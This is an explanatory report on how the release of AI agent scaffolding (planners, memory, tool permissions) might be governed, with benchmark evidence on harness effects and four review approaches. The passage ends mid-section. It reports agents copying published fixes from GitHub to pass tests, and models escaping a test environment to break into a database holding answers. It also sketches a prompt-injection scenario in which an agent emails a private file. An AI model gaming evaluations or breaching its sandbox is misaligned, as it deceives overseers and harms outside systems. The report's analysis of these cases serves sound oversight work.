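# Governing the release of agent scaffolding such as planners, persistent memory and tool integrations

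## What agent scaffolding is and what it means to release it

Agent scaffolding, which engineers also call a harness, is the software around an AI model that lets it work on a task over many steps. It runs the model in a loop and supplies plans, memory, tools and permissions. The model itself is a trained network that turns an input into an output, which changes nothing in the world until another program acts on it. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, says that without tools, the model can only reply with text. An agent is a model and its scaffolding working together toward a goal.

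Companies that build models have a procedure for releasing them, that is, for making them available to new groups of users, but scaffolding often goes out as an ordinary software update. Governing its release would mean deciding which updates should get their own review, who does the review, and what happens if an update fails it.

Writers in the field define "agent" differently. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that handle long tasks, use it to mean only the model and the prompting that turns its outputs into actions, and call the rest the harness. Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, uses "agent" for the whole loop of model, tools, memory and feedback. The wider definition suits release decisions better because users always get the model and the harness together.

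### One bug fix, turn by turn

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* documents a kit that lets outside developers build on Claude Code's loop, and it describes one small job as an example. A developer types a request to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. The scaffolding combines that request with a standing set of instructions, descriptions of the available tools and any earlier conversation, and sends it all to the model. The model's first output is a request to run the test suite. The scaffolding runs it, and three tests fail. The second output is a request to read auth.ts and its test file. On the third turn, the model requests an edit and then another test run, and all three tests pass. The fourth output is a plain-text report of the fix with no tool request, so the loop ends.

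In all of this, the model only produced text that named a tool and its arguments, and the surrounding program ran the commands. Most of what anyone could govern in scaffolding happens between the model's request and its execution.

A planner splits a goal into steps and decides what comes next. A job of four turns barely needs one, but longer jobs do. The planner can be little more than a tool that the model calls to write its plan. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows part of the tool list that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, sends to the model, which includes a tool for updating the task plan. Claude Code has similar tools for tracking tasks, and a plan mode in which the model can explore and propose changes but not edit the source files. It can also start subagents, which are further model runs that each do part of the job and return a summary. On business platforms, a person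 may draw the steps instead. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents and found visual canvases for designing workflows on 8 of the 13 business platforms among them.

Before a tool runs, the scaffolding checks whether it is permitted. Anthropic's kit lets developers list tools that run without asking, list tools that never run, and choose a mode that governs everything else. A developer can allow only shell commands that begin with "npm", which is how the tests run in the example, and require approval for every other command. In the default mode, a tool outside the allow list triggers the developer's own approval routine. If there is no such routine, the scaffolding blocks the call.

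The run continues after a refusal. The model receives a rejection message instead of the tool's result, and its next output typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. So if a rule blocks one command but leaves an equivalent one open, the model may simply use the other.

Where a tool runs also affects which safeguards apply to it. Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox, which limits the folders a command can write to and whether it can reach the network. Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only the shell tool. Tools that users connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking agents to outside services and data, have to enforce their own guardrails. Similarly, Claude Code copies each file before editing it so that the user can undo the edit, but it has no such copy when it changes a remote database.

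The scaffolding adds each result to the model's input for the next turn, so the input keeps growing. A model can take in only a limited amount at once (its context window), and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it. Context compaction then replaces the earlier part of the run with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may be lost at this point, so a safety rule typed at the start of a long run may not hold. It advises users to put lasting rules in a separate file that loads in every session.

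Compaction works within a single run, whereas persistent memory carries information from one session to the next. A new Claude Code session starts without the history of earlier ones, but the product saves notes as the user works, such as notes on the user's preferences. It loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of these notes, whichever comes first, at the start of the next session. Chen and colleagues class long-term memory as a property of the system, independent of how much text the model can attend to at once. A note from the auth.ts job about how this project runs its tests could shape every later session without changing the model's weights (the numbers set during training).

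The loop stops when an output contains no tool request, when the user interrupts, or when the run reaches a cap on turns or spending. A cap of two turns would have ended the example before the edit. Anthropic's kit has neither cap by default, though its documentation recommends a budget for agents in production.

### Who builds which part

One company can build all of this, but often several parties do, including the deployer, which is the organisation that puts the agent to use. InfoQ's *The Agent Harness* compares two builds of the same finance assistant, one on a managed harness from Amazon's cloud division and one that a team assembles itself from the LangChain software library and a separate gateway to the models. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a different split, in which the customer defines the task, tools and guardrails, and Anthropic runs the agent.

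| Component | Who may build it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Model developer | GPT, Claude and Gemini models, on which almost all the agents in the Index rely |
| Loop and compaction | Model developer, product company, open-source project or deployer | Codex; Perplexity's Comet browser; Browser Use; the LangChain finance assistant |
| Planner | Builder of the loop, or the deployer | Codex's plan tool; a workflow that a business user draws on a canvas |
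| Permission rules | Builder of the loop sets defaults; deployer or user adjusts them | HubSpot's Breeze, where approval is on by default and the customer can change it |
| Tools | Any of these parties, or an outside service | Claude Code's file editor; a weather service that a user connects over MCP |
| Persistent memory | Builder of the loop supplies the store; agent and user fill it | Claude Code's notes file |

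Developers can also separate the parts and recombine them. Staufer and colleagues found that 7 of the 30 agents have open-source harnesses, including Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and that 20 accept tools over MCP. Codex can send its requests to any server that follows the same interface, so the harness is not tied to OpenAI's models, as InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) points out. Even if OpenAI tests Codex thoroughly with its own models, someone else can run the harness with a model that OpenAI has never examined.

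How much any one party can see varies accordingly. OpenAI controls both the model and the scaffolding of ChatGPT Agent and can see how people use the product. HubSpot's Breeze runs on OpenAI's models inside HubSpot's platform, and the customer shapes each agent by filling in a template. Staufer and colleagues call the result a joint product of the platform and the customer, neither of which fully controls or sees the other's contribution.

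### How a company releases a model

The largest developers follow a fairly settled order when they release a model. They test it against capability thresholds, which are levels of skill in fields such as biological weapons or hacking at which the company's own policy calls for stronger protection. They then add safeguards based on the results, publish a system card describing the tests and safeguards, and decide who gets access and on what terms. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are well-known policies of this type. But Staufer and colleagues could link only 15 of the 30 agents in the Index to a safety framework, and for 10 they found no such document.

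The system card for ChatGPT Agent covers compliance with usage policy, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), false statements, fairness, hacking, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Safeguards can be as mundane as a limit on outputs per user, a filter on unsafe requests, or an account requirement.

This stepwise approach to release goes back to GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI built four sizes and at first published only the smallest, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). It released the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the largest, with about 1.5 billion, in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI held back the larger versions for fear of fake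 news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. Larger models tended to write more coherently, so findings from a small one could inform the decision on the next.

During the nine months, OpenAI signed agreements with four academic partners, which studied how readily people believe generated disinformation, how extremists might use the model, what biases it has and how well software can detect its text. Partners could not share the model, had to report every four weeks, and had to submit any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher. In May OpenAI published sample outputs from all four sizes, including the two it was still withholding, so that others could train detectors. Its staff monitored online forums and found people discussing misuse, but no large-scale misuse and no clear cases of people sharing malicious code. Solaiman and colleagues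 concede that this kind of monitoring would probably miss a state or a sophisticated criminal group.

Withholding the full GPT-2 model also became less effective over time. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible. Other people shared programs that connected the released versions to Reddit and Discord. Solaiman and colleagues saw little immediate danger in those programs, but they rated a future easy-to-use interface as a substantial threat because it would let people without technical skill misuse the model. Even in 2019, then, part of the risk came from software that OpenAI's staged release did not control.

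*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) interprets the GPT-2 release as an attempt to allow time for bias testing, for developing defences against misuse and for society to adapt. Developers usually choose who gets early access, and the paper warns that auditors may seem at risk of losing that access if they publish unflattering findings. It proposes that a neutral staged-release board choose instead.

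### The range from closed to open

GPT-2's stages are one option among several. Irene Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranges them in six levels:

1. Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the system, as with DeepMind's Gopher.
2. Gradual or staged: the developer releases the system in steps, as with GPT-2.
3. Hosted: people use the model through an interface on the developer's servers, as with the image generator Midjourney.
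4. Cloud or API: other programs can send requests to the model, as with GPT-3 at its launch.
5. Downloadable: users can run the model themselves, but the developer keeps back other components, such as the training data.
6. Fully open: the model, data, code and documentation are all public, as with BLOOM, which more than a thousand researchers built together.

Openness makes outside audit and research easier and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies, but it reduces the developer's control. A company can close hosted accounts and monitor API customers, but it cannot recall a file it has released. A plan to open up gradually can also fail, as it did when the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked 12 days after its first hosted release.

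Solaiman lists what a developer may release under three headings: the model itself, material for analysing its risks, and material for replicating it. The list does not include planners, memory or tool connections, which is unsurprising for a study of systems from 2018 to 2022. Parts of the same agent can also sit at different points on Solaiman's range from closed to open release. Codex's harness is near the open end, while the closed OpenAI models behind it are at the API level.

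*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, meaning whether a component is available, from access, meaning whether people can use it in practice. Anyone may download Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, but running it takes at least eight specialised processors, at a cost of about $200,000. A good interface, by contrast, makes a model usable by people with little technical skill, including malicious ones. Scaffolding has a similar effect because it changes what users can do with a model without changing how openly the model itself is released.

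### Changes after the review

ChatGPT and Perplexity both appeared in 2022 and added their agent features later. Smaller changes arrive with far less notice. For example, Claude Code has an auto mode in which a classifier, a program that sorts actions by risk, reviews most of the agent's actions and blocks the risky ones instead of asking the user. Auto mode was the default only for subscribers to four plans until version 2.1.283 made it the built-in default for every interactive session in the terminal and in the VS Code editor. That software update changed who approves an agent's actions without introducing a new model.

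The mismatch can also arise when the model changes. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so engineers added resets to the harness. It warns that such fixes rest on assumptions about what a model cannot do alone, which become outdated as models improve. The combination of a new model and old scaffolding therefore needs its own test.

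Published reviews rarely cover a model together with its scaffolding. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific system cards for only four of the 30 agents: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Yet a recurring result in Chen and colleagues' survey is that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness. A model can pass its threshold tests and go on sale as a chatbot, then six months later may be running with a planner, notes from every earlier session and a connection to the user's email. The system card will still describe the model correctly, but not these additions. Company rules differ on whether such changes require another review, and it remains an open question which of them, if any, should count as a release.

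## How much capability scaffolding adds

The case for reviewing a planner or a new tool separately depends partly on how much more the agent can do with it. Researchers have measured this by keeping a model fixed and changing the scaffolding. Their results range from no detectable difference to a gain of about 80 percentage points. Much of this variation comes from differences in what they compared and whether they measured accuracy or cost.

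### Expressing a gain as training compute

Five extra points on a mathematics exam and five on a coding test may be very different improvements. To make such gains comparable, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts them into one unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which pre-training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement without the enhancement. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage of building a model, and compute is the amount of calculation it uses.

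The gain from an enhancement is C′ ÷ C, where C is the compute used to train the model and C′ is the estimated training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to match the enhanced model's score. A gain of 1 means that the enhancement did not improve the score.

Language Agent Tree Search (LATS) is a scaffold that tries several actions at each step, estimates how promising each one is and explores the best branches further. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 in LATS outscored GPT-4 with ordinary prompting. Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how much compute was used to train either model, but common estimates are about 2 × 10²⁴ operations for GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. On those estimates, LATS improved GPT-3.5's score by as much as a more than tenfold increase in training compute would have. LATS also needs many more model calls per answer. It generated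 five candidates at each of up to eight levels and called the model twice for each candidate, for a total of up to 80 calls, compared with one for ordinary prompting.

The method can also produce extreme estimates. On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, LATS scored 71 and a simpler agent loop scored 32, a difference of 39 points. On the same test, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 15 points with about ten times the compute. If every 15 points requires another tenfold increase in compute, a 39-point gain requires 10^(39/15), or roughly 400, times as much. Davidson and colleagues extrapolated from only two data points and call the estimate very uncertain.

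"AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining" surveys techniques for improving trained models and estimates how much extra training compute would produce the same gains. Most of the techniques were equivalent to more than a 5-fold increase in training compute, and many to more than a 20-fold increase. Teaching a small model to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase on some benchmarks but didn't improve translation, even though one of the tools was a translator. Having a second model choose the best of 100 candidate answers was equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase on a mathematics test. When a technique needed extra training, that training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run.

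These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they describe models from the GPT-3 and GPT-4 generations. They were also derived from other people's published results, which often allowed only a lower bound. A high gain can simply mean that extra training does little to improve performance on that benchmark. Scaffolding is especially hard to fit into the measure. Davidson and colleagues describe an agent that planned chemistry experiments and ran them on laboratory hardware. A model without scaffolding cannot do this, so there was no ratio to calculate.

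Their point that more people can make such improvements than can train a frontier model has held up better. They cite an estimate that the compute used to train GPT-4 cost $50 million, whereas many people could afford to build something like LATS. Adding such scaffolding to a model would not change its classification under a rule based on training compute.

### Cost and accuracy on a public leaderboard

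Agents have become much more elaborate since 2023. *Just a Wrapper?*, by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, uses more recent results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which publishes the accuracy and cost of agents on tasks such as software engineering, web browsing and scientific reasoning. The paper's data cover 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. HAL typically runs each model in at least two scaffolds per benchmark, one general-purpose and one made for that benchmark. In the general-purpose scaffold, the model takes every action by writing Python code.

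In the strongest cases, switching from the general scaffold to a specialised one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. The same group estimates that the price of a fixed level of AI performance falls roughly tenfold a year, so changing the scaffold could cut costs about as much as two years of progress. Most specialised scaffolds also improved accuracy, though some did so by using far more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write, and that customers pay for).

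Gundlach and colleagues then compared scaffolds and models by how much of the variation in scores each explained. A regression that predicted scores from the benchmark and cost alone accounted for about half of the variation. Adding the scaffold's identity improved the prediction more than adding the model's identity.

This does not mean that scaffolds matter more than models in general. The regression compares runs at equal cost, and the sample consists of frontier models, so differences between models explain less than they would in a sample that included small, weak ones. Nearly all the results are also relative to HAL's general-purpose scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues point out that many of the other scaffolds would have looked far better against a baseline without tools. The specialised scaffolds may also be overfitted to the quirks of one benchmark, in which case they would do worse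 on other work.

On GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks, the same change in scaffold helped some models and hurt others. Two models picked at random had only about a 58% chance of ranking in the same order under both scaffolds.

### Product harnesses against simpler ones

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, found a much smaller effect in February 2026. It mainly measures an agent's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent completes with 50% success. METR usually runs models in one of two scaffolds. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, one subagent advises on strategy, several propose actions and others rate the proposals, and only the top-rated action runs. Some readers doubted METR's results because they expected models to do much better in Claude Code and Codex.

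METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. It compared the scaffolds using a bootstrap, which resamples the results at random many times to show how much of a difference could be due to chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, or about half. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its time horizon.

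A person normally checks in while either product works, but no one did in METR's tasks. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, though no user was present. METR also thinks it plausible that GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model for coding, would use the Codex harness better. Because METR compared working scaffolds only with each other, its test does not measure how much scaffolding adds to a bare model.

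Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured cost as well as pass rates. They ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen passed 48% of the tasks in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax passed 38% in Goose and 46% in each of the other two. With so few tasks, even that 8-point gap was at the edge of what chance could produce.

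The token counts were much further apart. With Qwen, Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task and OpenCode used about 1.15 million, roughly 40 times as many. OpenCode took only slightly more turns, so most of the gap came from its higher token use per turn. Vats and Golev acknowledge that part of the gap may come from differences in how the harnesses report tokens.

The harnesses also tended to fail in different ways. Goose usually stopped when it was stuck, OpenHands more often submitted a wrong solution or ran out of turns, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. Agents with the same pass rate can therefore need different kinds of supervision.

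Small gaps like these are hard to interpret because an agent rarely gets the same score twice. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) therefore reran the same model in the same harness and used the change in outcomes as a baseline. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness with a single command-line tool, mostly on software repairs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. At the median, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of the 45 hardest tasks. Switching the harness also changed 13%, and switching the model changed 26%.

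No harness led across all seven models, but a few pairings of model and harness showed real effects. On a larger set of 445 tasks with Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, probably because Claude Code prompted the model to continue when a response hit the length limit and OpenCode did not. Of the 34 OpenCode runs that ended at the limit, 33 failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent.

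### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

The largest recent gap comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. An agent's score depends on whether it finishes and on how many actions it needs compared with a typical person.

In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The model's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

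| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | about $26,000 | about $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | about $41,000 | about $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | about $38,000 | about $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | about $50,000 | about $23,000 |

Astra scored higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than at any effort setting in the Standard harness. The gap between the two harnesses was widest at low effort, about 80 points. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every setting in the table.

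OpenAI had run into the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes it to two features of the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and it dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model had to work out the game again on each turn and gradually lost the record of its earlier moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the truncation with compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens.

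This is under-elicitation, or testing a model in a way that brings out less than it can do. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its own models, but ARC Prize later measured a similar gap itself.

ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. The Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter shows how a model performs with the context features its developer built for it. Mixing the two can badly distort a comparison. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, still a very large improvement.

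Companies other than a model's developer can also find a better harness for it. According to TNW, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 but cleared every level with a harness Nvidia built.

### Why the findings differ

Large gaps between scaffolds also appear outside puzzle games. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models on general-assistant tasks in a ReAct loop and in two scaffolds with separate planning steps. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 was right 84% of the time in the best scaffold and 56% in ReAct. The gap is 28 points if runs affected by a software fault are excluded, and 14 points if they are counted as failures. The planning steps may not explain the whole gap, because ReAct had a web browser while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor.

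| Study | What changed around the model | Effect on results | Effect on cost or effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | General-purpose scaffold to a specialised one | Usually better, sometimes worse | Up to about 100 times cheaper at equal accuracy |
| METR | Its usual scaffold to Claude Code or Codex | No significant difference in time horizon | Not compared |
| Vats and Golev | Three open-source coding harnesses | 0 to 8 points | About 40 times the tokens per solved task |
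| Liu and Han | Three production coding harnesses | Mostly within 5 points, with exceptions | From under 10% to 3–4 times |
| ARC Prize | Minimal memory to retained reasoning and compaction | 37 points between the best scores, about 80 at low reasoning effort | About 28% cheaper |
| Starace | Plain loop or separate planning steps | Up to 28 points | Plain loop made about three times the tool calls of the leanest scaffold |

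Much of the spread comes from the baseline, because a harness can look better largely when the alternative is missing a part. METR replaced one competent scaffold with another, so there was little to gain. ARC Prize's Standard harness lacked a kind of memory that OpenAI trains its models to use. Liu and Han mention a starker case from another group's benchmark, in which the same harness scored 19.1% through a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% through a complete one.

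The benefit of scaffolding also depends on the task. An agent repairing software can reread files to recover what it has forgotten, but an agent playing a game may have to use another move to relearn what an earlier one revealed. This probably explains some of the difference between the coding and ARC-AGI-3 results. Even within software repair, OpenCode's 14-point lead over mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash shrank to less than 2 points on the larger set of tasks.

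Some harnesses may suit particular models. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that companies gain by training a model inside their own harness, and *Harness-Bench* (2026) cites a benchmark on which proprietary models did best in their makers' own agent systems. The evidence for GPT-5 is mixed. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that its scores on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, range from 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent to 49.6% in OpenAI's Codex. The leaderboard entries are public submissions, though, so they may differ in more than the harness. METR found no such advantage for Codex over Triframe.

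Scaffolding can also change cost greatly with little change in accuracy. Vats and Golev cite results in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 57.8% using 3.9 million input tokens in one harness and 52.1% using 256.9 million in another. A lower cost still matters for safety because it lets someone with a fixed budget make many more attempts.

### Whether better models need less scaffolding

There is a reasonable case that the gains from scaffolding shrink as models improve. Asking a model to reason step by step began as a prompting trick, and OpenAI now trains its models to reason before they reply. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the trick improved performance on many benchmarks as much as increasing training compute more than ninefold. Scaffolding can also contain fixes for weaknesses that later models may not have, as Anthropic found with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

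Some of the coding results also suggest that stronger models depend less on the harness. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 to 38 of Liu and Han's 45 hardest tasks in every harness, including the one with a single tool. Removing either the file-editing tools or the command line from Claude Code changed Claude Opus 5's total by at most one task. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) also cites Harness-Bench's finding that weaker models are more sensitive to the harness.

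Starace tested the claim directly, registering the prediction before collecting the data. With the faulty runs again left out, the claim held for Anthropic's models on the easier GAIA tasks. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, the smallest model, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder tasks the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points respectively, so Opus, the strongest of the three, depended on its scaffold as much as Haiku did.

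One explanation is that scaffolding stops mattering on a task once the model can nearly do it unaided. On Liu and Han's larger set, Opus 5.5 scored between 93% and 95% in all three harnesses, which left almost no room for a difference. The gap may return on harder tasks. Davidson and colleagues found that some enhancements became effective only in sufficiently large models, so a stronger model can sometimes make better use of the same scaffold.

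How much capability scaffolding adds also depends on the part of the scaffolding. ARC Prize gave Astra a sandbox to run its own code in, and the model wrote map readers, search programs and planners for individual games. A model that can do this has less need for a planner written by someone else, but Astra still needed the sandbox. Better models will probably make some prompts and fixed workflows unnecessary. They will still depend on scaffolding for access to files, accounts and earlier work, which determines what an agent can affect.

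Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to remain important or become more so, although they say their data cannot show a trend over time. The results so far do not support a general rule that the gap will close, and a release policy should not assume that it will.

### What one scaffold can establish

A capability test with one scaffold can show that a model can perform at least as well as it did in the test, given the same tools and budget. If the agent crosses a danger threshold, the developer has enough reason to add protection without first trying a better scaffold, but it still needs to check that the result is genuine. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents had web access and downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network.

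A low score is much weaker evidence. Someone who saw only Sol's 13.3% might have concluded that the model was very bad at learning unfamiliar games, when the harness was discarding what it had learned. Starace cites another case: Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on software repairs with little elicitation and 62.2% with more. He notes that METR's researchers treat their published time horizons as reasonable lower bounds for this reason.

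Testing with one scaffold also cannot show which of two models is more capable, because another scaffold may reverse their order. It cannot show how the next scaffold update will affect performance either. Liu and Han cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one harness, which found that token use nearly doubled with no significant gain in score. Most updates may improve scores as little, but those that restore lost memory or connect a missing tool could have a much larger effect.

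The obvious remedy is to test a second scaffold and rerun the first to see how much its score varies between runs. This works only if the test has enough tasks. Liu and Han calculate that they would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time with 45 tasks, but a 5-point difference four times in five with 445.

No developer can test every scaffold that someone might build after release. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, in which protections begin below the capability level considered dangerous. The right size is unclear. Their estimates would justify a wide buffer, whereas METR's results suggest that a developer who already tests with a good scaffold needs a smaller one. None of these studies measured scaffolding gains on the biological-weapons or hacking tests that company thresholds use, so the size of the buffer for the most serious risks is still largely a guess.

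## When a change to scaffolding should count as a release

A safety buffer allows for scaffolding that a developer cannot foresee, but the developer still has to decide which of its own updates need a new review before release. Some would review only the model, some each component of the scaffolding, and some the whole agent. Others would require no advance approval for any of these and set rules only for what people use agents for. Companies mix these approaches, so the same company can appear as an example of several.

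### Reviewing only the model

If a developer tests a model with the strongest scaffolding it can find, the result should also hold for any weaker scaffolding that someone adds later, so those additions would not need separate reviews. This approach also puts the burden of testing on the few companies that can train a frontier model.

The legislation that the largest developers propose would not obviously cover a new planner for an existing model. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, says OpenAI wants mandatory national safety rules that are "capability-based". Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, offers principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before they begin training a new frontier model or using it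 internally. Regulators could block a release if they judged the risk unacceptable.

Model-only review depends on very thorough testing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes testing meant to approximate everything a determined attacker could get out of the model, using the most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available at the time. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation of a model's capabilities among the features that company policies share.

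The weakness of model-only review is that a better scaffold may appear after the test, so OpenAI treats any one-time result as a lower bound. A defender can answer that the developer should retest the model when that happens, and OpenAI says it monitors elicitation techniques and reassesses its evaluations as needed.

That answer covers capability but not mistakes. Testing how much a model could help someone build a weapon does not show whether an office assistant will obey an instruction hidden in an incoming email. Long runs can also bring out behaviour that shorter tests miss. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one such case, in which OpenAI paused internal access to a long-running model.

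### Reviewing each component

Component review would require separate approval for each new planner, memory system or tool connection. Its main attraction is that components are reused across products. Most of the agents in the AI Agent Index accept tools over MCP, so a flaw in one popular connector could affect many products. A component is also small enough to check properly. For example, a reviewer can establish that a mail connector can read messages but cannot delete them.

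This approach seems to have no prominent advocate as a general rule for scaffolding, though companies do something similar in other areas. Mathur reports that Anthropic assesses significant algorithmic advances for safety before building them into its training. OpenAI reviewed its research workloads one at a time after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which its agents broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided which workloads could safely resume.

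But much of the risk comes from combining components. A tool that reads web pages and a tool that sends email might each pass review, but an agent with both could read a malicious page and email a private file to the page's author. An agent with ten optional components has 1,024 possible configurations, so nobody will test them all. The effect of a component also depends on the model, as the GAIA results showed. Component review is a good way to find defects and confirm permissions, but it cannot show that an agent is safe.

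### Reviewing the whole agent

Whole-agent review examines the model, its scaffolding and its setting together. The argument for it is that harm depends on what an agent can do and what it can reach, and neither the model nor any one component determines both. Safety engineers have long reviewed systems this way. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. An agent's context includes its tools and permissions, so a change to either can invalidate the safety case.

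OpenAI has moved in this direction with *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. The access part of that test is about scaffolding, because access comes from tools and permissions.

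One objection is that coding agents change often, so a review that takes weeks would either delay harmless fixes or become a formality. Customers also configure many agents themselves, as HubSpot's do, so one product may be thousands of slightly different agents. Automation helps with frequent changes. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI noted that it can now improve models without major new training runs and that its tests must keep up, so it built a suite of automated evaluations. It also expects most deployments to need few new safeguards because they can reuse existing ones. Neither automated evaluations nor reused safeguards help much with customers' configurations, which a developer may never see.

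### Regulating only the use

Restricting use would set rules for what people do with the technology without restricting the technology itself. The same email tool can send invoices or scams, and no reviewer can tell in advance which it will send. A rule against scams also still applies after every software update, while a technical review may be out of date within a month.

Anthropic and OpenAI both address part of the problem with use rules, but neither relies on them alone. The version of Anthropic's usage policy that took effect on November 12, 2026 adds controls for cases in which Claude takes physical actions autonomously, according to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025 and now handles the risk partly by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating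 misuse. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* argues that monitoring after deployment is often a better answer to manipulation than testing a model beforehand.

A use rule needs a user who can obey it or face a penalty for breaking it. In the Hugging Face incident, the models were taking a test of hacking skill. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that they left their isolated environment and broke into a database that held the answers. No customer had misused the models. Use rules also take effect late, which is tolerable for a stream of spam but not for an irreversible action.

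Of the four, whole-agent review fits the risk best because users and attackers both interact with the whole agent. An update may not need a complete review, since much of the evidence from earlier model tests and component checks will still apply. The practical problem is to work out which evidence no longer applies.

### OpenAI's triggers for a new review

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, already covers some changes to scaffolding. It applies to a new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, if no existing Safeguards Report deals with the risks at that level. OpenAI gives four examples:

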